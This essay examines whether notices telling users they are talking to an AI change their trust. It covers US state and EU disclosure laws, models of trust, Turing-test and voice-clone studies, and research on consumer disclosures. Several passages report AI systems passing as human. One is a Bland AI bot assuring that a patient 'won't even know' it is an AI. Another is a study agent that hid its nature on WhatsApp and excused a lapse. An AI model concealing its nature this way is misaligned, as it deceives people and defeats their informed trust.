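# Does telling users they are talking to an AI change their trust?

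## What bot-disclosure rules require and what they assume

Bot disclosure is a notice telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and not a human. Legislators began writing rules about it in the late 2010s, when their main worry was bots that posed as people to sell goods or sway elections. The rules multiplied after chatbots became fluent enough to give advice, keep people company and handle complaints. Defenders of the rules usually argue that people who know a machine is answering will treat its answers with suitable care. Researchers can test this claim about how people behave.

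A woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure might ask the chat service on a pharmacy's website, late one evening, whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. A banner above the text box reads "You are interacting with an AI system", and she gets a quick, friendly reply that a few days on a low dose should be fine. Seeing the banner might lead her to call a pharmacist in the morning, since ibuprofen can work against blood-pressure drugs. She might also share less about her health, or trust the answer a little less but follow it anyway. If she already assumed that a machine would answer at that hour, she learns nothing from the banner. If she expected a pharmacist, she learns that she is talking to an AI, but she still doesn't know how reliable its advice on drug interactions is.

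### The main types of rule

The oldest type of disclosure rule bans deceptive bots. According to *I Am Robot*, a briefing by the law firm Perkins Coie, California's ban took effect on 1 July 2019 and was the first of its kind in the United States. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Clear and conspicuous disclosure is a complete defence. The wording seems to leave out a sales bot that passes as a person but describes its product accurately, because the buyer isn't deceived about the content. It also seems to leave out a bot that befriends lonely people without trying to sell them anything or influence their vote.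 DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), a law firm's comparison of state statutes, says the required intent may often be hard to prove.

The California Legislature's bill *Bots* (2025) would have replaced the intent requirement with a general duty. Any bot that a reasonable person could take for a human would have had to identify itself at first contact, answer truthfully when asked, and never mislead anyone about what it is. A committee held the bill in August 2025, which left the 2019 wording in place.

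The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) bars a business from using a chatbot in trade in a way that may lead a reasonable consumer to believe they are dealing with a human, unless the business gives clear and conspicuous notice. The seller's intent does not matter. DLA Piper points out that a plaintiff also does not have to show that the bot misled or injured anyone.

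The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) chapter requires sellers to disclose their use of AI only if a customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. Licensed professionals such as therapists must disclose it at the start, without being asked, when a client deals with generative AI in a high-risk exchange, such as one that collects health data or gives advice on which the client might base a significant decision. A seller who breaks the rule risks an administrative fine of up to $2,500 per violation, but one whose AI identifies itself at the outset and throughout is safe from enforcement. Requiring customers to ask helps those who already suspect they are talking to a machine, but not those who are completely fooled, because they never ask.

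According to DLA Piper, the older federal law against deceptive business practices requires a company to disclose a chatbot only if the chatbot's presence is both unexpected and material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. An enforcer has to show that both conditions are met. Some of the newer state laws apply whether or not they are, so legislators in those states have in effect assumed that both conditions hold.

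The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. Article 50(1), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to design any AI system meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, at the latest during the first interaction. Providers are the companies that develop a system, or have it developed, and market it under their own name. The duty applies even if nothing is being sold and no one intends to deceive. It exempts systems that the law authorises for police work and cases where, given the context, it is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, older chatbots get no grace period for this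 notice, and fines for breaches of Article 50 can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026), which do not bind the courts, confine the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left" about the nature of the interaction. A broader reading could have exempted many systems, since few people open ChatGPT believing that a person will type the replies. Under the guidelines, a provider must work out who is likely to meet the system, including people outside its target market, and how observant an average member of that audience is. Children, older people and people with disabilities lower the expected level. If the general public can reach the system, and the public includes vulnerable people for whom its nature is less plain, the provider cannot use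 the exception. Coding assistants available only to professional developers and computer-controlled characters in single-player games therefore need no notice, but help-desk chatbots and robotic pets that closely resemble live animals need one. *Always read the label*, the law firm Reed Smith's advice to companies, works on the assumption that the duty also covers general-purpose chatbots.

The European Commission lets providers choose how to tell users they are talking to an AI, but some methods are not enough on their own. These include a line in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant", and a statement that "this system uses LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind current chatbots). One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually suffice, with periodic reminders in riskier settings. The Commission also warns providers about "banner blindness", in which users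 stop seeing a notice that appears everywhere.

Article 50(1) requires only that an ordinary chatbot make its artificial, non-human nature explicit. For AI agents, systems that book, buy or negotiate for someone, the Commission also asks for disclosure of the person on whose behalf the agent is acting. The notice need not cover how often the system makes mistakes or what its owner wants from the conversation. Before this duty applied, ChatGPT gave no initial notice that it was an AI but did carry a standing reminder that its answers might contain mistakes, according to *Bots* (2025), a Californian analysis of the failed bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. For the woman with the sore back, the reminder about mistakes is arguably more useful than a notice that she is talking to an AI.

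Some US states have passed laws specifically for companion chatbots, which people use for an ongoing personal relationship. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with such laws as of 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require a clear and conspicuous disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, though some require it once and others require it repeatedly. All twelve also require a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide.

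The law is still changing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced across 37 states in 2026. On 28 October, New York's governor signed another law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, it bars twelve kinds of unsafe feature for minors, including pretending to be human. Congress could undo much of this. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a draft that would override state AI laws.

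### Three aims

Supporters of these rules have different aims, and often several at once. One is to prevent deception as a wrong in itself. The legislator who wrote the Californian bill argued for this when she told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that Californians have a right to know "who—or what" they are interacting with. The committee's analysts retell an example that shows the appeal of this aim. Journalists at *WIRED* tested a customer-service bot from Bland AI in a mock call from a dermatology office. When they said the patient might feel uncomfortable talking to an AI, the bot replied that she "won't even know she's talking to an AI agent". Most readers will feel this is wrong even if the bot gives good skin-care advice.

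Article 50(1) also aims to calibrate trust. On its page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the European Commission says it expects that knowing they are interacting with an AI will help people make informed decisions and "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". The guidelines themselves add the aim of avoiding overreliance.

The remaining aim is to prevent harm, such as emotional dependence or a mental-health crisis that goes unnoticed. DLA Piper's lawyers trace the companion-chatbot laws to this concern more than to commercial deception. The California State Association of Psychiatrists also warned the committee that undisclosed bots in online psychiatric support could spread misinformation, lack real empathy, breach confidentiality and make existing conditions worse. Few of those dangers depend on the bot being undisclosed,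 since a chatbot can give a suicidal patient the same bad advice with or without a disclosure banner.

A rule can therefore fully achieve one aim and do nothing for the others. A man might talk to a companion chatbot for three hours every night, with a disclosure notice at the top of each session. Nobody has deceived him, but he may still believe whatever the chatbot tells him about his brother, and he may have stopped answering his brother's calls.

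Defenders of disclosure can reply that preventing deception is reason enough to require it. A patient has a claim to know that a student is examining her, even if the student is as good as the consultant and she would have agreed anyway. That claim doesn't depend on a trial showing that telling her improves her health. This is a strong reply, and no experiment on trust can refute it. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that requiring all bots to disclose, including those that deceive nobody, serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment right to free speech. The committee's analysts called both points debatable and saw a strong case that the public has an interest in knowing whenever a person might reasonably mistake a bot for a human.

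The argument from deception supports telling people who might be wrong about what they are talking to, but it gives little support to telling people who already know. It gives no support to the idea that a chatbot with a notice is safe enough to leave otherwise unregulated. Those conclusions need an argument from calibration or from harm, and both arguments depend on what users do after reading the notice.

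### Trust, reliance and how experiments measure them

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that another party will serve one well when it could let one down. Reliance is behaviour, acting on what the other party says or does, whatever one's attitude. The two often occur together, which is why official documents tend to mention them together, but a person can have one without the other. A tenant who thinks chatbots make things up might rate one two out of seven for trustworthiness, yet send the letter it drafted unchanged because he has until midnight to contest an eviction and cannot pay a lawyer. If an AI disclosure lowered his rating to one, a study of attitudes would count that as a success, but it would have made no difference to his case. Conversely, someone may think highly of a chatbot's medical knowledge and still go to the doctor.

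Trust is calibrated when it is high where a system deserves it and low where it does not, so a general fall in trust is not necessarily an improvement. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 pieces of sound advice and 20 pieces of bad advice, and users without a notice follow 90% of each, or 72 sound pieces and 18 bad ones. If a notice makes users warier of all advice, so that they follow only 60% of each, they follow six fewer bad pieces but also 24 fewer sound ones. A notice that improved calibration would reduce the bad advice users follow and leave the sound advice mostly alone, but it is hard to see how "this is an AI" could by itself help them tell the two apart. To detect such an improvement, a researcher has to vary the quality of the advice as well as whether users see the notice.

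The standard way to measure a notice's effect is to randomly assign people to a chat with the notice or to a comparison condition. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the notice. In some experiments the comparison group sees no label, while in others it sees a false label saying that the partner is human. The second design measures how differently people respond when they believe they are talking to a human rather than a machine. That difference can be large even if adding an honest notice to an ordinary chatbot would change very little, because most users of an unlabelled chatbot may have already guessed that it is a machine. Only the comparison with no label matches a legislator's choice between requiring a notice and not requiring one.

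Researchers mostly measure trust with rating scales. People rate from one to seven how much they agree with statements such as "I could depend on this adviser", and the researchers average the answers. They measure reliance by behaviour, recording whether people buy the product, accept the recommendation or send the money. In one common task, people guess a number, see advice and can then revise their guess. Someone who guesses 200, sees advice of 300 and changes the guess to 250 has moved halfway to the advice, and that fraction is the measure of reliance. Researchers can also measure confiding directly, by how many personal things users tell the system or how intimate those things are.

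To compare studies that use different scales, researchers calculate a standardised effect size, d, by dividing the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. If people with a notice average 4.5 on the seven-point scale, people without one average 4.8, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then d is −0.3/1.2, or −0.25. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A d of −0.25 means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one without the notice would show more trust about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the notice had no effect.

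A study of a few hundred people can only estimate d, so careful authors also report a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. With 200 people in each group and an estimate of −0.25, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.45 to −0.05. This range excludes zero, so the researchers would report a statistically significant fall in trust, but the fall could be anywhere from trivial to nearly medium in size.

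A small study can miss a real effect, so a non-significant result does not show that the notice does nothing, though readers often take it that way. To support a claim that any effect is too small to matter, a researcher uses an equivalence test. She sets the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, and checks whether the data rule out anything that large. In the usual version, the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. If the estimate is −0.05 and there are 200 people per group, the interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.11 and the test narrowly fails. With 1,000 per group, it runs from about −0.12 to 0.02 and the test succeeds. The test's weak point is the limit, which is a judgement about what matters, and a researcher who hopes for a null result may set it too high.

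### The argument in five premises

Put as an argument about protection, the case for bot disclosure has five premises:

1. Users do not already know that they are dealing with an AI.
2. They notice the notice and understand it.
3. Knowing lowers unwarranted trust.
4. Lower trust changes behaviour in a protective direction.
5. The gain exceeds the cost.

Defending disclosure only as a remedy for deception requires just the first two of these premises, and a weak version of the first is enough, because deceiving even a few people wrongs them. Defending it as a way to calibrate trust also requires the premise about trust, and defending it as a way to prevent harm requires the premise about behaviour as well.

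A notice protects a user only if the premises about knowing, noticing, trusting and acting all hold, so the losses at each step multiply. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 users in 100 think they are talking to a person and half of them take in the notice, which leaves 15. Six of those come to trust the system less where it deserved less trust, and three of the six do something different as a result. A notice that works on about half of the remaining people at each step could therefore protect only three users in 100.

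The AI Act makes an exception for obvious cases, evidently to account for users who already know they are talking to an AI. The European Commission reads this exception narrowly, arguing that people's general awareness that chatbots exist does not mean they recognise one when they meet it, and that recognition is getting harder. Defenders of disclosure rules could also argue that a notice may remind people of something they know but have stopped thinking about. That is plausible, and the Commission does speak of ongoing awareness, but the claim then becomes that a notice lowers trust even in people who already know they are talking to an AI. Evidence from people who learned this for the first time cannot establish that claim.

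Supporters of disclosure disagree about whether it should raise or lower trust. In the Californian analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answers the worry that notices might put customers off by asserting that transparency "fosters trust" and that users who know they are speaking to a bot can "engage with confidence". The Commission expects the same knowledge to curb overreliance. Both could be right if they mean trust in different things. People might trust online services more because nobody is tricking them, while being more guarded toward the particular chatbot they are using. But if the notice makes that chatbot seem honest, and users trust its advice more as a result, then disclosure would increase trust even in a bad chatbot, contrary to the premise that knowing lowers unwarranted trust.

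Even if disclosure lowers trust, it may not protect users. The tenant with the midnight deadline relied on the system completely despite trusting it little. Wary users may give the system less information and get worse advice, or leave it for a search engine or a friend who knows less. Whether wariness protects users depends on what they turn to instead.

Some benefits of disclosure rules would not depend on users' trust. A company that has to disclose a bot may decide to keep human staff instead, or may drop a scheme that worked only while customers thought the bot was human. Experiments on users will not measure these effects. It is doubtful how far the benefits extend to the most dangerous cases, since bad actors would probably not disclose, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concedes. The committee hopes that notices from honest companies will teach the public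 how common bots are and make people more vigilant. The notices could equally make people less vigilant, if those used to seeing bots labelled take an unlabelled one for a human.

A disclosure banner is cheap to build and takes a second to read, so it might be worthwhile even if it helped only three users in a hundred, provided those three would otherwise have lost their savings. But less visible harms could outweigh that benefit. People may refuse good advice because a machine gave it, they may see so many notices that they stop reading them, and a legislature may never pass stronger protections because it believes the notice has already dealt with the problem.

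## Whether the notice tells users something new

Users learn nothing from a notice if they already know they are talking to an AI. Whether they know depends heavily on where they encounter it. People rarely mistake a chatbot for a human when they open its own website, but they may well mistake an AI caller for one when they answer a call from an unfamiliar number.

### A simple model

Suppose a user thinks, with probability p, that her partner in a conversation is a machine. She would trust a partner she knew to be a machine at level M, and one she knew to be human at level H. If her trust before the notice is an average of the two levels, weighted by how likely she thinks each kind of partner is, it equals pM + (1 − p)H. A notice that she reads and believes moves her trust to M. Subtracting gives

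change in trust = (1 − p)(M − H)

The factor (1 − p) measures how much of the notice is new to her, and (M − H) measures how much her trust would change if all of it were new.

As an illustration, suppose users rate their trust in a machine (M) at 50 on a 100-point scale and their trust in a human (H) at 60. A user who is already 98% sure she is talking to a machine loses 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 points of trust, when the notice confirms it. A user who is 50% sure loses 5 points, and one who is only 5% sure loses 9.5. If trust scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a researcher would need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point drop, and about 157,000 per group for the same chance of detecting the 0.2-point drop.

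An experiment could therefore find no effect for two different reasons. The participants may already have known they were talking to an AI, in which case the same notice might matter a great deal on a phone line where callers expect a person. Or they may have learned this from the notice but trust machines and people equally, in which case a more prominent notice would not lower their trust. A researcher can check by asking the participants who saw no notice whether they thought they were dealing with a person or an AI. The design with a false human label estimates only M − H.

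The average can also hide the effect on the people the rule is meant for. If 98 of 100 users are certain they are talking to a machine and the other two are certain they are not, average trust still falls by 0.2 points, but it falls by the full 10 points for each of those two users.

The formula omits two effects that a notice can have even on users who are already certain they are talking to an AI. The notice can remind them of that fact, and it may make the provider seem honest, since a company with something to hide would be unlikely to volunteer the information. That inference is weaker once the law requires every company to give notice. If s is the effect of the reminder and h is the effect of seeming honest, the change in trust is (1 − p)(M − H) + s + h. When p is 0.98, almost any effect large enough to detect must come from s and h. The reminder probably lowers trust and seeming honest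 probably raises it, so the two could also cancel out and produce a null result.

### What people believe without a notice

A p of 0.98 is realistic for a chat window. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 98–99% of the participants asked knew that they had talked to an AI, with or without a label. The setting explains much of this, since people are much worse at recognizing an AI without that context.

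In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, people try to identify a machine from conversation alone, without cues from the setting. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each participant hold two five-minute text chats at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then pick the human. Someone who could not tell them apart would pick the machine half the time. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the person 73% of the time when the researchers had instructed it to play a humanlike character, and 36% of the time when it had no character to play. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, which suggests that some of the wrong answers were guesses.

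People still could not reliably spot the AI in longer chats. In a fifteen-minute version with 205 new participants, people picked GPT-5, again given a character to play, as the human 59% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that the university's own students did slightly better than people recruited online, possibly because they shared a campus and could quiz each other about life there.

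These percentages don't give p for ordinary users, because the participants knew that exactly one of their two partners was a machine and had a real person for comparison. Someone chatting with a stranger on a dating site has neither advantage. The drop from 73% to 36% also means that an operator can make its bot much harder to recognise just by writing a character for it.

Readers of a written message have even less evidence of its origin, because they cannot ask questions. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), participants' guesses about who wrote an unlabelled AI-written policy message were mixed, which puts p somewhere near a half. Expertise may not help much. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which experienced academic reviewers struggled to tell ChatGPT's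 abstracts from those written by people.

On phone calls, whether the notice tells users something new depends on how much they hear. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, copied the voices of 220 people with a commercial tool and played clips, averaging about five seconds, to 300 listeners. The listeners recognised 61% of the copies as AI and 67% of the real voices as real, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. The voices were all strangers' voices, and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a copy may be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well, such as a partner or close friend.

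Listeners get more clues from a whole exchange. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 397 people to judge from recorded spoken dialogues whether a speaker was human or a machine. Most of the machine recordings lasted 20 to 60 seconds. The judges took nine voice systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. What the systems said made about as much sense as what people said, but their intonation was too regular and they rarely hesitated or said "um". Judges who knew AI well were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew it least. The researchers collected these judgments by September 2025, so newer voices may do better. They had also evened out the pauses between speakers, which removed a clue that a live caller might notice.

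*The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026) contains live video calls between 200 participants and AI agents instructed to pass as human. The agents' delay in replying was noticeable, averaging 3.8 seconds, while English speakers usually leave about a quarter of a second. The participants did not know in advance that they would meet an AI, but afterwards 80.5% said they had realised within ten seconds and only 1% said they never had. Similarly, in an earlier phone experiment, *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), 3.75% of participants said, after learning that the caller had been an AI, that they had never suspected it.

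These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the researchers' question revealed that the video calls were with an AI. They asked people how long it took them to realise this, and few would answer "I didn't". Some may have had a vague feeling that something was off and later remembered it as realising they were talking to an AI.

### Scams that conceal the AI

Research on romance scams shows how misleading such memories can be. In these scams, fraudsters build an emotional bond with their victims over weeks of messages, then steer them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) simulated the bonding stage with volunteers who believed they were taking part in a study of online relationships. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a trained member of the university's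 staff. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that made small typing errors, waited before replying and went offline at night.

The participants trusted the AI more than the human and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four). Some had doubts during the week, usually because their partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that the partner was human. When the AI forgot a participant's name, it blamed a bad memory, and the participant accepted that. But when the researchers revealed at the end that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. If they had asked only afterwards, they might have concluded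 that almost nobody was fooled.

The study's comparison of AI and human partners is weaker than its evidence of deception. The sample was small, the two partners recommended different kinds of app, and the human partners had only six hours of training. The study also had no group that saw a notice, so it cannot show how much trust would have fallen if participants had known they were talking to an AI. Some might have stayed fond of a partner that listened well, as people do with companion chatbots. The study does show that educated people can chat with an AI every day for a week and still think it unlikely that they are talking to one.

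People listening to scam calls make a different mistake, often taking human callers for AI. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played the openings of 16 scam calls to listeners, who correctly judged whether the voice was human only 37.5% of the time. Most listeners labelled six of the eight AI clips human and five of the eight human clips AI. The study had only 22 listeners and two human speakers, so the below-chance score may mostly reflect a couple of unusual voices. But *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a study of 4,100 US adults, also found that listeners correctly identified human callers only 24% to 46% of the time. Of everything that study measured, how persuasive listeners found the caller best predicted whether they would comply, regardless of whether they thought the caller was human or AI. This hints that the gap between M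 and H is small for this kind of call.

The formula also fits less well when users are generally suspicious. A user who can't tell whether she is talking to a machine or a person may trust it less than she would if she knew it was either one, because she suspects someone is trying to trick her. An honest notice could then raise her trust, even though she trusts machines less than people.

### Knowing and keeping in mind

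So far p has stood for what a user believes when unsure whether their partner is an AI. A harder case is the user who is sure it is an AI but stops thinking about it. Suppose a student has worked on an essay with a chatbot for two hours and starts telling it about her mother's diagnosis. If her flatmate asked who she was talking to, she would immediately say it was a program, but she may not think about that while she types.

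Philosophers call a belief dispositional if a person holds it even when she isn't thinking about it, and occurrent if she is thinking about it at that moment. The student has the dispositional belief all night that she is talking to a machine, but she may go an hour without the occurrent one. Surveys are poor at detecting such a lapse, because asking people what they are talking to makes them think about it. The near-unanimous answers in chat-window studies therefore don't show how many users had the machine in mind while they were chatting.

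To adapt the formula to this case, let q be the share of the conversation during which the user has in mind that the chatbot is an AI, and suppose that she trusts it as she would a person the rest of the time. A reminder then changes her trust by an average of (1 − q)(M − H) for as long as it works. If q is 0.6 and the other numbers stay the same, her trust falls by an average of 4 points, although she learned nothing new. This is one way to quantify the reminder effect s.

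The student may not be slipping into trusting the AI like a person. People absorbed in a novel can cry over a character without believing that the character exists or would give good financial advice. She may likewise be responding to kind words without trusting the AI more than she would on reflection. A researcher could test this by asking users at the start what they are talking to, keeping only those who answer correctly, and showing a random half of them a reminder late in the conversation. If the reminder changed which advice they followed next, it would have affected them in some way other than by telling them something they didn't know.

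Defenders of disclosure have some reason to worry that users will forget they are talking to an AI. Gausen and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, point out that people increasingly use AI by voice, inside ordinary messaging apps, and for role-play, which blurs the line between a character and the system behind it. They also share the European Commission's worry about banner blindness. A single notice before the first message reaches users when they are least likely to have forgotten what they are talking to, and it has scrolled out of sight two hours later, when it might help.

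A user who remembers that she is talking to an AI may still misunderstand what that means. She may believe that a nurse reads the conversation, or that the system checks every dose against a medical database. A notice can move her trust only to her own M, the level at which she trusts machines, and that level may be badly wrong. If she thinks AI hardly ever makes medical mistakes, her M might be 80, and learning that she is not talking to a pharmacist would raise her trust.

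### Who would obey the rule

The Californian committee conceded that bad actors would probably not disclose their use of AI. This matters most where p is low, because those are the users a notice could inform. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters got a call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington, Cooper and Farid recount that the consultant behind it was later fined $6 million and charged with crimes including voter suppression. Someone willing to risk such penalties was unlikely to add a notice that would expose the deception.

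Notices are even less likely to reach the victims of organised fraud. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims forced to work there. All 34 of those interviewed from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT daily to polish messages, translate them or draft replies. Fully automated romance scams had not yet appeared, partly because forced labour was still cheaper. Scam operators will not tell their targets that they use AI, and the models themselves may deny being AI if instructed to. It is also unclear how a notice should describe a conversation in which a human worker pastes in replies written by ChatGPT.

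We can allow for this by multiplying the formula by c, the probability that the operator obeys the rule. On a company's help-desk chat, c may be close to 1, but p is about 0.98, so the expected change is only about −0.2 points. In a romance scam, p might be 0.05, but if c is 0.01, the expected change is about −0.1. For a clinic that phones its patients with a humanlike voice agent, the expected change is −4.5 points if half the patients would think a receptionist was calling and nine in ten clinics obey the rule. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a notice rule informs people most when a law-abiding business uses AI where its customers expect a person. The mock dermatology call with Bland AI's bot is an example.

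## When consumer disclosures change behaviour

When a clinic complies with the law by telling a patient who expected a receptionist that she is talking to an AI, the notice protects her only if she takes it in and then acts more safely because of it. Legislators have relied on the same two steps for more than fifty years in mandated disclosure rules for borrowers, diners and shoppers. These rules require a seller, professional or provider to give people stated information before or while they choose. Economists have measured how several of these older rules affected buying, borrowing and repaying, and the effects range from substantial to almost none.

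### The dispute over mandated disclosure

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) is the best-known case against requiring disclosures. The two American law professors searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred mandates, which apply to pawnshops, dog breeders, travel agents and schools for traffic offenders, among others. They then reviewed research on whether such mandates work and concluded that the mandates regularly fail.

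The professors think the failure is inherent. A legislator has to choose the right facts and the right amount of them. The seller, who may profit from the customer's ignorance, has to interpret the rule and carry it out. The customer has to notice the disclosure, read it, understand it and use it in a decision she may not want to make. As with the five premises behind bot disclosure, if any step fails, the disclosure fails. Many people also lack the reading or arithmetic skills to use what they receive, and most of the others would struggle with an Illinois lending statute the professors quote, which relies on the "Rule of 78ths". Even someone who could master any one disclosure can't master all the disclosures she receives in a year, which the professors call the accumulation problem.

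Ben-Shahar (2014) argues in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". One such harm, in his and Schneider's view, is that it can crowd out better regulation. They offer no general replacement because they doubt that any single technique could suit so many different problems. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) want policymakers to decide which problems need a response and then work out what kind would help.

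Part of this critique does not apply to a bot notice, which is short and contains no arithmetic. But the accumulation problem still applies, as the European Commission's worry about banner blindness suggests. The critique is also narrower than its slogans suggest. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that information can help people decide, but they object to standard disclosures that a legislator has chosen in advance, and "You are interacting with an AI system" is about as standard as a disclosure can be.

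*Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, argues in reply that the two professors ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, had already tried to explain why some policies succeed. They began as sceptics, studied fifteen American and three international disclosure policies, and found both costly failures and clear successes. The successful policies gave people facts they wanted, at a time and place and in a form that let them act. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, say the information has to become "embedded" in the everyday decisions of both the people who use it and the organisations that disclose it.

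The colour-coded scale for the threat of terrorism, which the US government introduced in 2002, was a failed disclosure that resembles a bot notice. Anyone could see the colour and understand that orange was worse than yellow. But when the level rose, millions of Americans had no idea what to do differently, and many people and organisations soon ignored the scale.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider disagree with Fung and colleagues more about whether better design can make disclosure work than about how often it fails. Rewording or moving a bot notice won't achieve much if Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right, but Fung and colleagues' view implies that it could work when the fact that the other party is an AI is relevant to a choice the user is about to make.

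### Whether people see the notice

Almost nobody opens online contract terms. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

Bakos and colleagues tested the "informed minority" hypothesis, which holds that low readership might not matter because a few careful buyers can keep sellers honest in a competitive market. To win those buyers, a company has to offer everyone decent terms. But if only one or two shoppers per 1,000 read the terms, the minority looks too small. A company with 10,000 shoppers would have 10 to 20 readers. Even if all of them left over an unfair clause, the company would lose at most 0.2% of its potential customers, and the clause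 could easily earn more than their business was worth.

Making licence terms more prominent hardly helps. *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* tracked 47,399 households' visits to 81 online software retailers and found that shoppers were only about 0.36% more likely to view a licence when the seller displayed it more prominently. Those who read it were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided.

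More users should read a banner above a chat box than a linked licence, because they don't have to click on anything. The banner is more like the "sponsored" label on a paid article or post, which is also short and in plain view. In *Going Native* (2016), Wojdynski and Evans showed 242 people an advertisement written like a news story and labelled as paid content. Only 17 of them, or 7%, recognised it as advertising. In a second experiment, which tracked readers' eyes, most people looked at a label in the middle of the story, but fewer than half looked at one at the top. Readers apparently skip the top of a page, where a chatbot's banner usually goes, to get to the part they came for.

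*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled the experiments on these labels. On average, the labels made people more likely to recognise advertising, more aware that someone was trying to persuade them, and more resistant to it. People also thought somewhat less of the brand. The average may overstate the labels' effect, since participants in an experiment tend to look at what they are shown. The comparison with AI is also limited, because a "sponsored" label tells readers that someone paid to influence them, while a notice that they are talking to an AI doesn't tell them what its owner wants.

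### Calories, loans and hygiene grades

Calorie labels on menus and packages come close to ideal conditions for a disclosure to change behaviour. People see the number while they are choosing and can easily switch to another item. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covers 25 studies, 18 of them randomised trials, according to HealthDay's *Calorie Labeling of Foods Leads to Small Reduction in Energy Selected* (2025).

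Cochrane's *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption* reports that people shown calorie labels chose 1.8% fewer calories on average, which is 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal, or about two almonds. The reviewers think this could still matter, because most adults gain weight slowly and a small daily change adds up over the years. The average may also reflect a larger effect on fewer people. It would be the same if nine in ten diners ignored the label and the tenth chose 108 fewer calories. Anyone who expects an AI disclosure to change behaviour a great deal needs a reason to think it will have more effect than a calorie label, because it gives people much less to go on than a number beside every dish.

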